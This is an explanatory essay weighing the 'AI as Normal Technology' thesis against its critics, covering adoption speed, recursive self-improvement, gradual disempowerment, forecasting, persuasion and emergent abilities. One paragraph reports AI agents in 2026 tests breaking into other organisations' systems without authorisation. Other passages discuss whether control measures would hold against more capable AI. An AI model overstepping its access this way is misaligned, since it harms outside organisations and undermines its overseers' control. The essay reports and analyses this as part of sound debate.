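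Medicine and driving illustrate why the later stages take time. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which cannot help detect a case before the doctor does. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours, but self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop because companies could not let them crash in order to learn.

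Kapoor and Narayanan also expect people to stay in charge. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect more human jobs to consist of telling it what to do and checking the results. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that both men read in draft, lists some of the safeguards they have in mind, such as tests before release, constant monitoring, and giving each system only the access its job requires. Companies have a motive to use these safeguards, since an AI that often goes wrong is bad for business.

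Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they aren't claiming that life will go on much as before. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say "normal" means that people should treat AI like other powerful technologies and that its effects will depend on what people do with it. They deny that the word means "predictable" or "mundane".

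The thesis is hard to test because it is partly advice. If people hand a great deal of power to unreliable machines, it will fail as a prediction but look wiser as advice. Second Thoughts reduces the argument to a prediction that AI has no fast route to abilities that would set it apart from past technologies, and a choice to keep people in control. Past technologies may be evidence for the prediction, but they can't guarantee that people will make that choice.

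### Electric motors in old factories

The main historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners often stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine, and put each one where a shaft could reach it, even if the work would have gone better elsewhere. The shafts had to keep turning even if only one machine was in use.

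Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Factory owners who bought an electric motor often put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery, and they took about twenty more years to reach 50 percent. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Workers also gained more freedom in how they did their jobs, so owners had to hire and train them differently.

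David estimated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the sharp acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist DeLong uses the same history to explain why the benefits of such inventions take so long to appear in official statistics.

This is good evidence that people can take decades to reorganise around a very useful invention, but some causes of the delay don't apply to AI. Many owners had steam-driven buildings that still worked and no reason to tear them down, and power companies had to build stations and lay cables, whereas AI reaches anyone who has a phone. But AI probably does require similar trial and error to find out how best to organise work around it.

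AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes how much even this will matter. The Project's forecasters, who include Kokotajlo, think that Kapoor and Narayanan focus on the most careful users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt AI. They also argue that a language model fits into existing work much as a human assistant would, so employers don't have to reorganize their workplaces to use it.

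In the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan answer that having access to AI is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. They also cite a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The figure for "clinical decisions" is much higher largely because that category covers much more than second opinions. Neither figure shows how often a chatbot changed what a doctor did.

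The US Census Bureau has better figures, because it regularly asks a large sample of firms the same question. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share follows an S-curve at this pace, half of firms will use AI in about three and a half years, and 90 percent in about nine. The rise from 5 to 50 percent would take about eight years, compared with twenty for electric motors in factories.

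The comparison is rough, since one figure counts firms and the other counts horsepower. A shop whose owner asks a chatbot to write an advertisement also counts the same as a bank that has reorganised around AI, so 22 percent probably overstates the effect on the economy. The figures support the claim that AI spreads over years rather than weeks, but they also suggest that it is spreading considerably faster than the historical example.

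### Machines that do the inventing

Most critics accept that people managed past technologies tolerably well. They argue that some condition that made this possible has ended or soon will.

The AI Futures Project argues that the past record depended on people doing the inventing, so inventions came no faster than people could think of them and test them. If AI takes over AI research, each generation of systems could help build a better one, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in cautious hospitals, would not delay this process, because AI companies face few regulations and know how to use their own products. In 2025 the Project's forecasters expected the process to begin within two to ten years. They think it would lead to systems far more capable than people, which could help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials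 to cut red tape.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a machine can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. A new drug, for instance, would still need trials on people. AI research also needs computing power and data from the real world, and researchers tend to focus on the same fashionable ideas.

A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, helps to show what this disagreement depends on. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast as before, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole gets faster by a factor of

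1/((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 80 percent of the work instantly, research goes only five times as fast, because the other 20 percent takes as long as ever. At 99 percent, it goes a hundred times as fast. Slow human steps therefore limit progress severely until AI can do nearly all the work, and then the limit disappears quickly.

Anthropic, an AI company, wrote in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. Even if this 26 percent now took no time, the formula would give a speed-up of only about 1.35, but the share has grown very fast, from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside check is useful. In a small one, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the research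 questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

In their guide, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if recursive self-improvement happens. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that it has happened, but Anthropic's figure makes it harder to treat the possibility as remote.

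### Slow change and change in kind

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of the case for slow adoption but denies that it makes AI normal. It argues that the speed of adoption depends on institutions, so it is weak evidence about the technology itself. The essay grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035, but it objects to their reference class because earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI does some of the thinking. On this view, displaced workers have always been able to move to work that needed a human mind, but that is ending.

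Kapoor and Narayanan reply that when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to other tasks, including some that don't exist yet. They also think it makes little sense to compare AI with people working without it, because people will use AI too.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers with the example of chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. According to the paper, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Kapoor and Narayanan know this history but consider chess unusual because fast calculation matters so much in it. The paper responds with protein folding, where accuracy had stalled at about 40 percent until the AI program AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

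These examples show that people can stop adding anything to a particular task, but not that this will happen to every task that somebody would pay for. Still, the history of working horses shows that a long record of finding new work can end.

Part of the dispute is only about the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to improve gradually over a few decades until it can substitute for people in much of what they do. If he does, the post argues, "normal" is the wrong word. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, writing that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

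The dispute is about more than the word. AI could change society completely through many small steps, just as a child becomes a very different adult without a sudden change on any birthday. Gradual change is reassuring only if people can still correct a mistake after each step, and some critics doubt that they will be able to.

### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and companies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. In 2024, more than four fifths of US federal revenue came from individual income and payroll taxes, which people pay mostly out of their wages. A government that impoverished its workers would soon run out of money, and badly treated workers can strike. If AI did the work, governments and companies would have less reason to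 care what most people want.

The process they describe requires neither a sudden jump nor a disobedient machine:

1. A company replaces workers with AI because its competitors are doing so.
2. People who earn less have less influence over companies and politicians.
3. Politicians pay more attention to whoever owns the machines, and write rules that suit them.
4. These rules make it easier to replace more workers.

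Slow adoption offers less protection here than against accidents. People would have more time to notice, but each step might look reasonable to whoever takes it, and the people who lost most would be least able to reverse the change.

Oil provides a partial test, because a government that sells oil depends less on taxing its people. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that major oil exporters tend to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil generally did not make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on taxpayers, at least if the institutions existed beforehand. But oil states still need teachers, nurses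 and police, so they don't show what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

The textile industry needed the British weavers, but they had neither votes nor legal unions. Their case is a reason to doubt that being needed is enough to secure people a share of the wealth. It isn't strictly necessary either, since democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, who mostly don't work but do vote. Kapoor and Narayanan would add that people will still have jobs supervising AI. That helps only as long as human supervision is worth paying for, which is part of what the critics dispute.

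Kulveit and colleagues identify a condition that held for every past technology and plausibly helped make the outcomes acceptable. Nobody knows how much it contributed compared with votes, courts and newspapers. If it mattered a great deal, good results from steam and electricity are weak evidence about how a technology that removes it will turn out.

### Dangerous knowledge

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that nature may contain undiscovered "recipes for ruin", which are simple and cheap ways to cause a catastrophe. The lithium reaction in Castle Bravo, for example, was a fact of nature that the bomb's designers had missed. A very capable AI could find such facts much faster than people do. Making the AI obedient would not solve the problem, because it would also help anyone who wanted to use these recipes. The most destructive knowledge has been hard to find and hard to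 use, and Nielsen thinks this condition may end.

Bostrom's urn gives a rough idea of how much speed could matter. Suppose each major discovery has a 0.3 percent chance of being a black ball. After 30 discoveries, the chance of drawing at least one is about 9 percent. If AI increased the number of discoveries to 300 in the same period, the chance would be about 59 percent. The 0.3 percent is only an illustration, and faster research would also find vaccines and other defences. Knowledge alone also isn't enough, since making a bomb still takes uranium and making a virus still takes a laboratory and practice.

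The argument from slow adoption doesn't apply to this danger because, as Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in a May 2026 post, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their answer relies instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on *resilience*, meaning strengthening society's defences so that an attack does less damage.

They prefer resilience to keeping powerful AI out of dangerous hands. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that foreign governments can match the leading models within months. They also object to rules that restrict companies because of what other people might do, that act before any harm has appeared, or that bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger they think its justification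 should be. This is a reasonable test, but it doesn't show that normal lawmaking will be fast enough. They also discuss why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, which people still have to build.

They also doubt numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In passages of the 2025 essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They add that nobody has a useful reference class for such risks, so forecasters' percentages are only personal judgements.

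The Project's forecasters compare this attitude with reactions to the new coronavirus in early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the virus's rapid spread, while the other relied on base rates and considered the very bad scenarios unlikely. The first camp was right. The forecasters acknowledge that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. Their example shows that a lack of precedent is a poor reason to act as if a risk were zero, though it can't show which camp is usually right.

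If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that AI catastrophe has no useful reference class, then the safe record of earlier technologies can't show that the risk is low either. They can still predict how fast firms will adopt AI from the history of electricity without contradicting themselves, because firms have adopted many technologies before.

### Two predictions and a claim about control

Kapoor and Narayanan made two predictions in 2025 that are easier to check. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think that in many real tasks, skilled people are already close to the best anyone could do, and most of the remaining error comes from chance.

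The AI Futures Project sees no reason why forecasting ability should be limited to the level people have reached so far. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters. Researchers later found amateurs, now called superforecasters, who did better, and then found that well-organised teams did better still. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that this misreads their position. They agree that people improve with better data and tools, and expect AI to be one of those tools.

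Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments open to both people and AI systems. A system built by Mantic, a British company, came eighth out of several hundred entrants in the summer of 2025 and fourth that autumn. AI can therefore beat most entrants, but many of them are amateurs, the questions cover much more than geopolitics, and the scoring rewards frequent updates, which are easy for a machine. Metaculus has also compared AI systems directly with a group of professional forecasters, which is closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (2025) reported that the professionals still had a clear lead. These results are consistent with the prediction, but they are poor evidence that it still holds, because companies have since replaced the models with much stronger ones.

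The evidence on persuasion is more damaging. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If the results hold up, trained people were not close to the limit of persuasion.

The prediction, however, was specifically about getting people to act against their own interests. Winning a debate changes opinions, and donors lose money but may be glad they gave it. A direct test would measure whether AI can talk people into something they later regret, such as a bad investment, but an ethics committee is unlikely to approve such a test with large sums. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as already false or soon to be false. That is premature for the predictions as worded, but the reason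 behind the second now looks weak.

In the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan also claim that people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But control is evidently hard enough that even leading developers sometimes fail at it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026; Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

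The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people. Its forecasters doubt that control would work against much more capable AI, just as a good password protects an email account from ordinary criminals but not from a determined foreign intelligence service. Nobody can test this yet. The argument from mechanisms holds only if people improve their controls faster than the systems improve, and a failure while the systems are still fairly weak gives people a chance to catch up.

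### Steep scores and a steady index

The two sides disagree less about whether AI will improve suddenly than the titles of their publications suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to play a gradually larger part in AI research. The AI Futures Project says its own model has no sudden jumps either, only very steep growth.

Researchers had already argued about sudden jumps in the abilities of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed tasks, such as three-digit addition, at which smaller models scored close to chance and larger ones did much better. They linked these "emergent" abilities to Anderson's *More Is Different*. If they were right, researchers could not learn what the next large model could do by testing small ones.

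Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability p, its chance of success is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
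| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column can rise steadily while the second stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The researchers found that more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps mostly turned into smooth improvement.

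*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) still found thresholds on some tasks with smoother scoring, so the matter isn't fully settled. All-or-nothing scoring is also appropriate for many uses, such as banking, where a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong.

The same contrast appeared in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best AI system scored 0.5 percent in March, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the same standard software around it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, rose at close to its usual rate. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the best score on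 the index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 or 15 since 2024.

A simple model can reconcile the two. Suppose that a system's chance of success depends on how far its ability C exceeds the difficulty D of the task:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here k controls how sharply the chance rises. If C grows steadily, the chance follows an S-curve, but its *log-odds* (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise in a straight line. Claude Opus 5 provides a third score, from July.

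| Date in 2026 | Best system | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The log-odds rose by about 1.1 a month until July and about 1.0 a month afterward. Someone who extended the line in July would have predicted about 66 percent for September. So the jump in scores is compatible with fairly steady progress. Three scores are too few to establish that progress was steady, and companies may have worked harder on these puzzles after the test came out, which would make the rise specific to this test.

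But nobody could have made the forecast in March, because a single score near zero doesn't show how fast the score will rise. The index would not have helped much either, since it measures general ability and nobody knew how difficult the puzzles were on its scale. Someone who watches only the index may see no sudden change even when a particular ability arrives within months.

This need not disrupt most businesses. At the rate in the Census figures, the share of American firms using AI rises only about three percentage points in six months. People defending against misuse may have much less time, because an attacker can use a new ability as soon as it works.
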